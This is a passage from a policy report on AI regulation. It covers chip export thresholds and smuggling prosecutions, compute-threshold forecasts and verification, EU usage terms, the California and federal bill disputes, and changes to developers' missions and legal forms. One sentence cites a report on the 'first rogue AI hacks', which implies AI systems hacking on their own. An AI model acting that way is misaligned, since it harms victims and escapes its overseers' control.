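| H800 | Same | Score about 15,800, connection 400 |
| H20 | Score of 2,400 or more with density of at least 1.6, or score of 1,600 or more with density of at least 3.2 | Score 2,368, density 2.9 |

The H20's score is 1.3 percent below the export-control threshold. A statistical test for bunching is unnecessary because Nvidia publishes its specifications and openly marketed these chips as compliant. The reward was large, with Nvidia reporting about $17 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

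The effect of the limits depended on which attribute Nvidia had to give up. Slowing the connection between chips hurt customers very little. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and explained in its technical report how its engineers had arranged the work to suit the slower links. Nvidia gave up more with the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's score and is therefore a poor chip for training large models. But BIS had not limited memory speed, which matters most when a finished model is writing answers, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

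Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a control threshold to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The government took until April 2025 to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. By August the administration had changed course and agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

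In January 2026 BIS went further, saying it would consider licences case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That range includes Nvidia's H200, whose score of about 15,800 is more than six times that of the H20. Exporters must also vet their buyers and rule out military use, so the policy is a hybrid of the "and" kind, with conditions on both capability and use. The limit rose almost ninefold, from 2,400 to 21,000, because of politics and not because Nvidia had evaded it.

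### Breaches of the end-use and end-user rules

Nvidia could sell the A800 to Chinese buyers openly, but buyers who wanted an A100 or H100 without a licence had to conceal the purchase. Court records describe how they did so.

In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people over the export of about 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through other countries. The defendants allegedly bought the chips through a company called Janford Realtor, which, according to the Justice Department, never handled a property deal. The next month prosecutors in Texas announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. They said workers in an American warehouse had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, Sandkyan. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting servers to China through a buyer in South-East Asia, and alleged the group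 set up thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to count. Most of these claims are allegations, though a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty.

Established suppliers have broken the rules as well. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that was buying under another name. Sellers can also be deceived. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the silicon for a different customer.

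Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very rough. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security put the 2024 figure somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why there are no better estimates. Export controls depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop a restricted company from renting equivalent computing power online, but the controls themselves don't provide any of these abilities.

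The two rules therefore failed in different ways. Under the performance limits, evasion was legal and visible, and the chips that reached China lawfully were worse than the ones BIS had restricted. BIS could read the specifications and write a new limit, though this took a year the first time and eighteen months the second. Under the end-use rules, evasion was a crime, but the chips that arrived had their full performance, and the government learned of the evasion only when investigators found the shipments. In the evasion condition, the performance limits imposed M, the cost of changing the attribute, on evaders, while the end-use rules relied almost entirely on p × F, the expected penalty.

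### How many models have crossed the compute thresholds

No model on the market had used 10^26 FLOP when the Biden administration adopted that threshold in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) put the totals in April 2025 at about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26, using a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computation went into notable models.

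Kumar and Manning then forecast both totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Developers would have to release 1.7 such models a month to reach even the bottom of the first range, and more than six a month to reach the top. Epoch AI's own projection, which the Center for Data Innovation quotes, is about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

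The forecast starts from the total computation available for AI, which Kumar and Manning expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that developers use 40 percent of it to train models for release, a share that falls to 30 percent in 2027. They then divide that amount among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models in each tenfold size band received roughly ten times as much computation in total as models in the band below. Each model also used about ten times as much, so every band held a similar number of models.

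Because of that regularity, a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year in the top band, which covers training runs within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Once the largest run reaches 10^27 FLOP, two full bands lie above the EU's threshold, which suggests around 30 new models a year. Another tenfold increase would add a third band. A threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would keep covering about 15 new models a year.

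A drawback of a relative threshold is that a developer could no longer be sure before training whether the law would cover it. A rival's larger run might remove it from coverage, and a model as dangerous as any from the previous year would stop being covered because other developers had trained larger models.

The figures also differ from the number of regulated models. The database includes only models that meet a notability test, so it misses some, especially smaller ones. It includes Chinese models whose makers may never offer them in Europe, and it leaves out companies that modify someone else's model and may take on duties by doing so. Kumar and Manning add that the rules themselves could discourage companies from releasing models above the threshold.

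It is not known whether developers already train models just below a threshold, and nobody appears to have published a bunching test for either 10^25 or 10^26. There are few developers, and the data are too coarse for such a test. An outside estimate of training computation can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the test would have to distinguish 9.5 × 10^24 from 1.05 × 10^25.

### Disclosure and verification of training computation

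The estimates are coarse because many developers do not disclose how much computation they use for training. OpenAI withheld the figure from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Meta, by contrast, reported in 2024 that it used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Stanford's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index listed training computation among four subjects on which the whole industry was opaque.

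The laws do little to make training computation public. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record the computation they used, but they give the record to the Commission's AI Office on request and don't have to publish it. California doesn't include training computation in its list of what a transparency report must contain.

Regulators mostly have to rely on what developers tell them. Ansari compared the EU's regime, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary system, and found that all three relied on self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were correct or that a developer had disclosed all its relevant training runs.

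Billing records are the best check available now. Cloud companies already log how many chips a customer uses and for how long. If Kestrel rented 10,000 chips for twelve weeks, its bill would show about 20 million chip-hours. At 5 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, Kestrel should report 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The speed is hard to verify, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and only Kestrel knows how much. An auditor could catch the company reporting a third of the true number, but probably not underreporting by 5 percent to stay below a threshold. Billing records also don't cover chips that a developer owns, and a customer can split a run among several cloud companies.

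Ansari rates other methods by how close they are to use:

- Software that recognizes AI training from power and network data has reached 95 percent accuracy, but only in clouds where nobody was trying to fool it.
- Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster of chips, but can't tell AI training from a climate simulation.
- Meters built into the chips would count operations directly. They need between 18 months and four years of development, and another four years before enough of the world's chips would have them.

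Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations. But engineers designed them to find faults, and they are accessible through the chip's own control software, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a developer that wants to cheat.

### More ability from the same training computation

Even an accurate count of training computation is a weaker guide to a model's capability than it was when the EU chose its threshold. At that time, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used 90 to 99 percent of the computation, and using more at that stage reliably produced a better model. A post by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team describes how later methods have weakened this relationship.

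Reasoning training is the clearest case of a large gain in capability from little extra computation. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer trains it further on problems with checkable answers, and it learns to work through many steps before replying. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on top of it. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on hard competition mathematics. The extra training probably used less than 10 percent as much computation as GPT-4o's first stage of training. Epoch AI believes the scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used the same amount of computation for more text prediction. These estimates are best guesses, since OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 came from or how much computation it took.

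Details DeepSeek published about its R1-Zero model show that reasoning training raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 10 to 71 percent, using roughly a fifth as much computation as the first stage of training.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", has a similar effect. DistilBERT, an early student model from 2019, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training computation. Meta used the method for the smaller Llama 4 models. New York's legislature included distilled models in the original RAISE Act, but the Center for Data Innovation notes that the March 2026 amendments removed them to match California's wording.

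A model can also become more capable after training, by computing for longer on each question or by using tools such as a web browser and a programming environment. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming this way, with no additional training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the European, American and British compute regimes and found that none attached any duty to computation at the time of use. Developers also compress capable models until they run on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can observe them.

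Developers adopted these methods because they produce better or cheaper models, and would have done so without any threshold, so their use is not evidence of evasion. Even so, a capable model can fall outside the law. Part of this gap may close by itself. When Epoch AI wrote, the computation used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon have made up most of total training computation. A threshold that counts later training, as California's does, would then include it, but would still not count distillation or computation at the time of use. Epoch AI still thinks training computation is useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, because the developers that spend the most will probably keep producing the most capable models.

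### Usage terms and self-classification in Europe

There is less evidence of how companies behave under the purpose-based rules of the EU AI Act, because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. But providers have already been adjusting their terms of use.

OpenAI revised its usage policies in October 2025. Customers may no longer use its models to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. The areas include education, employment, credit, critical infrastructure, migration and law enforcement, which nearly match the headings of Annex III of the EU AI Act. They also include "product safety components", a term from Annex I. The overlap with the Act seems deliberate. Google's policy similarly forbids automated decisions that harm people's rights in fields such as employment and housing unless a human supervises them. When businesses use Anthropic's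 models to advise consumers in areas such as law, health care and insurance, Anthropic requires review by a qualified professional and disclosure that AI is involved.

All three companies allow these uses on a condition. A recruiter, for example, may use the model to rank applicants if a person checks the ranking. This condition would help the companies little under the Commission's draft guidelines, which treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk. Allowing these uses makes commercial sense, since the companies would lose many business customers if they banned recruitment, credit and education outright. M is high when a company actually excludes a use and low when it only adds a sentence about human review.

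Meta has restricted some of its models by location instead of by purpose. Its licences for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images, and later for Llama 4, gave no rights to companies based in the EU. Meta had earlier blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation for holding such models back. Excluding EU companies was costly and, unlike a disclaimer about use, left little doubt about who was allowed to use the models.

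Surveys of how companies classify their own systems are old and small. The appliedAI Institute, a German organization that helps companies adopt AI, surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in 2022, and a third expected their systems to be high-risk. The Commission had assumed 5 to 15 percent. In a study published in 2023, the institute's staff examined 106 AI systems used in companies. They classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40 percent.

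Both studies predate the final text of the Act, including the exemptions in Article 6(3), and founders who answered the survey had nothing to gain by understating the risk. The studies are therefore better evidence of confusion than of evasion. If specialists with no stake in the answer could not classify two in five systems, a provider that chooses the class with lighter obligations will often have a defensible reason.

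### Who has declared that the American laws cover it

California keeps no register of the developers that SB 53 covers. When a company publishes the documents the law requires, it shows that it considers itself covered. Anthropic did this explicitly in December 2025, when it published a framework written for SB 53 days before the law took effect. It is harder to tell whether other large developers consider themselves covered, because several had published voluntary safety frameworks years earlier and a new version need not mention the statute. New York will have a list, but developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

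In Europe, signatures on the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI give a rough indication of how companies have responded to the rules. More than two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which concerns models with systemic risk. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, although the EU AI Act's duties still apply to it.

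The known disputes about SB 53 concern what covered companies must do. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only if a model combined that capability with the ability to act alone over long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had. SB 53 had in effect let the developer write its own tested-capability trigger, and the dispute was about how OpenAI interpreted the one it wrote.

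In a later, more serious case, SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI far exceeds both of California's thresholds, so the gap is probably in which incidents the law covers rather than which companies.

California also has not settled which companies the policies should cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. A week after the report, the state released what it called next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Heavier duties would give companies near the thresholds more reason to stay below them.

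### The dispute over a threshold of 10^25

In October 2026 a draft federal bill made the choice of threshold an open political dispute. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 37-page text, under which outside evaluators would examine the most powerful models every 180 days and a federal court could suspend one for 45 days. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, including any later fine-tuning, which is a tenth of California's figure. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. As in California, a second tier depends on $500 million in revenue.

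David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but argued that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November he argued that the threshold is about 100 times lower than the compute used by the leading models, around 10²⁷ FLOPs, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms.

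Anthropic's name does not appear in the draft, but Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, acknowledged that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino said the draft translated the company's published policy framework into legislative language and agreed that it could be improved.

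The framework and the draft bill treat start-ups differently. In the framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the duties apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial conditions are meant "to capture very large developers". The lower tier in the draft bill has no financial condition.

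When Kestrel earned $120 million a year and had trained one model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, it would have had no obligations under the framework unless it spent more than $1 billion on research, but the draft would have classed it as a frontier developer. Sacks's objection is therefore valid for the draft's lower tier but mostly doesn't apply to the framework. How much the objection matters depends on what the lower tier would require, since a start-up could publish a report far more easily than it could manage an outside evaluation every 180 days.

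The cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP also supports Sacks. At 5 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, a training run of that size takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs around $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will fall as chips improve. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $110 million.

The claim that the law would cover "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to defend. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide by the end of 2028, and the number of companies would be much smaller because large developers release several models each. The claim becomes more plausible if the law also covers companies that adapt existing models. The draft counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. On a strict reading, a five-person company that spent only a few thousand dollars fine-tuning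 a freely available model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP might have "trained" a frontier model. Adding a sentence that counts only the developer's own computation would rule out that reading.

Anthropic says it based its thresholds on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. Its framework suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, because that amount may fall. The Center for Data Innovation reports that a bipartisan House draft would move the threshold to 10^26. This would exempt more start-ups, but also any developer that reaches a dangerous capability at low cost. A revenue or spending condition would exempt that developer too.

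## Changes in AI developers' stated missions and legal forms

A law triggered by stated purpose would depend on the wording of developers' charters, tax filings and web pages. Developers can change that wording whenever they like, whereas they cannot undo a training run. Several leading AI developers have rewritten their stated missions in the past ten years, and some have also changed their legal form, much as American banks switch charters.

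### OpenAI's route from nonprofit to company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research group whose founders promised to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. In April 2018 it published a charter with a more specific mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-minded rival, and start helping it, if that rival comes close to building AGI first.

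In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, because training large models was becoming expensive and a nonprofit can't sell shares to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and profits beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI changed its legal form this time but kept the charter's mission.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan five months later, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In October 2025 the company abolished its profit caps and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public aim written into its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the directors and took about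 26 percent of the shares.

The mission also appears in OpenAI's tax filings. American nonprofits describe their mission every year on Form 990, a return that anyone can read.

| Filing for | Mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, and share plans openly |
| 2022 and 2023 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity", with no need for a financial return |
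| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its filing for 2024, submitted in November 2025. Fortune (2026) described this as removing all safety language from the mission and reported concerns that the company would now put profit ahead of safety.

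The absence of "safely" is weaker evidence of that than it looks. The new sentence OpenAI gave the tax authorities repeats the mission in its 2018 charter, which also lacked the word, so OpenAI had already used this wording elsewhere for seven years. OpenAI also dropped the phrase about financial return, which no longer fitted a company with ordinary shareholders. That deletion counts as honest under the test that separated honest corrections from evasive ones among investment funds.

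For a purpose-based trigger, the change of verb matters more. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI stated that its mission was to "build" general-purpose AI. In the later filing, the mission is to "ensure" that AGI benefits humanity, which an organization could try to do without building anything. A law covering organizations whose stated purpose is to build general-purpose AI would have applied to OpenAI under the old wording, but OpenAI's lawyers could at least dispute whether it applies under the new wording, even though the company is doing the same research.

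### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation can pay profits to its owners like any other company and gets no special tax treatment. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the form lets directors pursue shareholders' financial interests together with the interests of people the company materially affects and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The founders choose that benefit, so Kestrel could name clearer office writing and still try to build a superhuman AI.

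Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, gives a benefit corporation's promise limited force. The company must report to its shareholders on the benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the competing interests, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. Since 2020, a company has been able to give up the status with the approval of its board and a simple majority of its shares. Before then, it needed two thirds of the shares.

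Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation with the stated aim of understanding the true nature of the universe, but the company later gave up that status without telling the public. Outsiders did not notice until August 2025, when CNBC reported from public state records that xAI had ended the status by 9 May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit purpose when xAI ended the status. xAI has since merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

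Anthropic has remained a public benefit corporation but has reworded its stated purpose. Its first certificate of incorporation, from 2021, committed it to developing advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". By 2023 the wording was "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The change attracted almost no attention, and it is hard to name a project that only one version would permit.

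A second arrangement makes larger changes harder. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. Their special class of shares lets them choose a growing part of the board, and eventually most of it. In Delaware the board must approve an amendment to the certificate before shareholders vote on it, so directors chosen by the Trust could block a rewording that the other shareholders wanted. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

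Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, after announcing earlier that it had confidentially submitted draft registration papers. The listing makes its public benefit purpose slightly easier to enforce, because a shareholder can now sue with $2 million of stock, where before it took 2 percent of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic had appointed the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke as a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust earlier that year, and described the Trust then as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

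### "AGI" and "superintelligence" in names and missions

Developers have changed how they describe their technical goals even more often than they have changed their legal forms. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence. In May 2025 Meta had a unit called AGI Foundations. By the end of June it had created Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in August it dissolved AGI Foundations, which had existed for about three months. By then Zuckerberg had published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone.

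Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. Two months later he said AGI was not a very useful term. OpenAI's charter still uses the term, and the company's formal mission does not mention superintelligence.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has tied itself most closely to the word "superintelligence". Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two colleagues founded it in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They called this the company's mission, name and entire product roadmap. In April 2025, when SSI had nothing on sale, investors valued it at $32 billion.

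Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself and gave it rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI's board declared that AGI existed. The two companies rewrote these terms in October 2025, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team within two weeks.

The AGI clause in the old contract between OpenAI and Microsoft is the nearest thing to a real test of an AGI trigger, because declaring AGI had large financial consequences. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by disputing it, so neither could safely rely on the other's description of the technology. Their new contract sends any declaration to a panel of independent experts, which is closer to a test of substance than a declaration alone. However, this test applies to a single technology, and both companies can pay for the experts.

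### The order to call all AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The name had beaten "superior intelligence" in an online poll of the president's followers, with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, found no other consultation cited in the order.

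The order renames AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) without changing the legal category. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that SI takes over the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. In federal press releases, the new term therefore includes spam filters. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

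Agencies relabelled their pages quickly but not completely. Inside the Suits' online tracker, *The government stops saying AI* (2026), counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on AI.gov on 2 October. By 29 October the site was called SI.gov and the tracker counted no uses of "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still found both terms on State Department and Energy Department pages in December. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

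The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send the president draft legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name* that the draft must also address possible changes to existing statutory references to AI. No text had become public by early December, but the order does not require Kratsios to publish the draft, so a definition may exist that nobody outside the government has seen. Congress would still have to pass the legislation. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in a post Giella quotes that Congress will reserve the term for models at or near actual superintelligence.

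The order weakens "superintelligence" as evidence of what a company is trying to do. The day after the signing, Michael Dell, whose company sells computers, headed a product announcement "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence". Wiley expects federal solicitations to adopt the term, which would give contractors a commercial reason to use it too. A company that was trying to build a superhuman system could then keep the word in its mission and say it meant ordinary AI, as the government does.

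Making the term mandatory would make the problem worse. Trump said on 28 November that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon require it, though Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) notes that it was not clear how. If the commission required the term in listed companies' filings, every listed AI developer would have to declare an interest in Super Intelligence. The bill from Sanders and Casar avoids this problem because it defines artificial superintelligence by what a system can do.

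### One rule applied to six developers

A hypothetical law might impose safety duties on any organization whose stated purpose is to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. A regulator could read this law narrowly and look only at the organization's formal mission, or read it broadly and also look at team names and what leaders publish about the organization's goals.

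| Developer | Earlier date | Later date | Rewording that would release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2018, AGI that benefits humanity: not covered | 2025, a "superintelligence research company" in Altman's post: broad reading only | Withdraw the phrase |
| xAI | 2023, understanding the universe: not covered | 2025, same mission: not covered, unless some of Musk's remarks count | None for the mission |
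| Anthropic | 2021, advanced AI: not covered | 2026, advanced AI: not covered | None |
| Meta | January 2024, general intelligence: not covered | July 2025, Superintelligence Labs: broad reading only | Rename the lab and revise Zuckerberg's letter |
| Microsoft | 2024, no such team: not covered | November 2025, superintelligence team: broad reading only | Rename the team and its stated goal |
| SSI | 2024, one product, a safe superintelligence: covered | 2025, same: covered | New company name, mission and product description |

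In 2025, the narrow reading covers one developer, which has no product, and the broad reading covers four. If the legislature used the executive order's definition of Super Intelligence, the law would cover all six developers and anyone who sells spam filters.

Anthropic falls outside every version except the last, although its leaders expect no less of the technology. In 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which is close to the law's definition of superintelligence. Amodei said he did not use the term "AGI" because it is imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction, but a developer that wanted to avoid the law could use the same vocabulary.

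The legislature could define its terms to include AGI, for example by using "match or exceed" from the Sanders-Casar bill. The law might then cover OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could answer that its purpose is to ensure a benefit, and the dispute would again be about whether the law covers the verb "ensure". Adding synonyms to the law would cover more companies until their lawyers found a word it didn't list, as fund managers did when they replaced "Sustainable" with "Committed".

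OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft would probably lose about as little by rewording their missions as Kestrel did in the earlier example. xAI and Anthropic have nothing to reword. The rule would most burden SSI, the developer that had been most open about its aim, because SSI would have to give up the name under which it raised its money. Even SSI might lose little, though, because its investors know the founders and could hear the real plan in private.

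### Why the developers made these changes

No public evidence shows that any of the six developers changed its mission, name or legal form to escape a duty triggered by a stated purpose of building superintelligence, and American law contained no such duty. Most of the changes in vocabulary would also have made a developer more likely to trigger one, since Meta, Microsoft and Altman all adopted the word "superintelligence" in 2025. They had other reasons to use it, such as recruiting researchers. These cases therefore show how difficult it is for a firm to reword its stated purpose, but they are not evidence that firms did so to evade a duty.

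Past changes in AI developers' stated missions and legal forms are a poor guide to what the companies would do if those choices triggered legal obligations. European fund managers sought green labels while the labels helped sales, then gave many of them up once regulators spelled out the requirements. AI developers have so far had only the commercial incentive. If a stated mission to build superintelligence led to audits, companies could remove the word from their websites as quickly as they added it.

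OpenAI had a more obvious motive for converting, which was to raise money. The profit caps and the nonprofit's control made that harder, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, had reserved the right to reduce its investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the conversion, according to Bizz Buzz.

Two changes loosened duties that came with a stated purpose, though these duties arose under charity and company law, not AI safety law. A nonprofit must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and OpenAI wanted a structure in which investors could earn more from them. Musk called this stealing a charity. OpenAI responds that the Foundation still controls the company and now owns a very valuable stake in it. When xAI dropped its public-benefit status, it freed its directors from having to consider a public benefit.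 It gave no public reason, and the duty was so light that xAI may not have made the change to escape it.

### What restrained them

The attorneys general had the most effect. Charity law gave them authority over the nonprofit's assets, so OpenAI needed them not to object. Besides keeping the nonprofit in control, they obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee can also order the company to halt a release. The negotiations lasted most of a year. But the same officials had no comparable authority over xAI, which had never been a charity, or over the names that Meta and Microsoft gave their teams. These commitments also do not settle whether regulators can make a company pursue the mission it has kept.

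Current and former employees have both challenged and defended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, which he did within days. The board had the legal power to protect the mission as it saw it, but it could not run the company without its employees. In 2025 twelve former employees asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to consider their argument that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission.

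Publicity worked mainly when an official could act on it. Ebrahim's discovery about "safely" ran in several outlets in February 2026, including Claims Journal (2026). By then the filing was three months old and OpenAI's conversion was complete. A regulator applying a mission rule would need to compare each new version of a mission with the previous one when it appears, and would need old copies of web pages, which companies can delete.

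Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the most ambitious attempt to hold a developer to its founding purpose. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and he asked the court to make it return to its nonprofit structure. A win might have undone OpenAI's conversion from that structure. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland took about two hours on 18 May 2026 to reject his claims because he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict the same day. Goldman stresses in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

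The Free Press Journal reports that the time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and that Musk announced an appeal. Such limits favour an organization that changes gradually. OpenAI took ten years to go from a nonprofit to a company with ordinary shareholders. A critic who waits to see where the small early steps lead may run out of time to challenge them, but one who sues at the first step has little harm to show. A statute could avoid this problem by requiring developers to report each new version of their mission and setting a separate period for challenging each one.

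## Attempts to check whether organizations pursue their stated purpose

The jury in Musk's lawsuit never had to decide whether OpenAI had kept to its founding purpose. Officials in other fields regularly answer similar questions about charities, health apps and holding companies. Some read founding documents, and others study a company's advertising, accounts or internal records.

### The two tests for American charities

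An American charity that wants tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code must pass two tests. The organizational test requires its articles of incorporation to limit it to charitable or similar purposes (the purpose clause) and to reserve its assets for such purposes if it closes (the dissolution clause). Under the operational test, the organization must mainly do things that serve those purposes, and it may not pass its earnings to insiders.

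Anyone can carry out the first test in a few minutes by reading the articles. But since 2014 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has let small organizations apply for tax exemption on Form 1023-EZ, a short form on which they only attest that they qualify and do not have to send in their articles.

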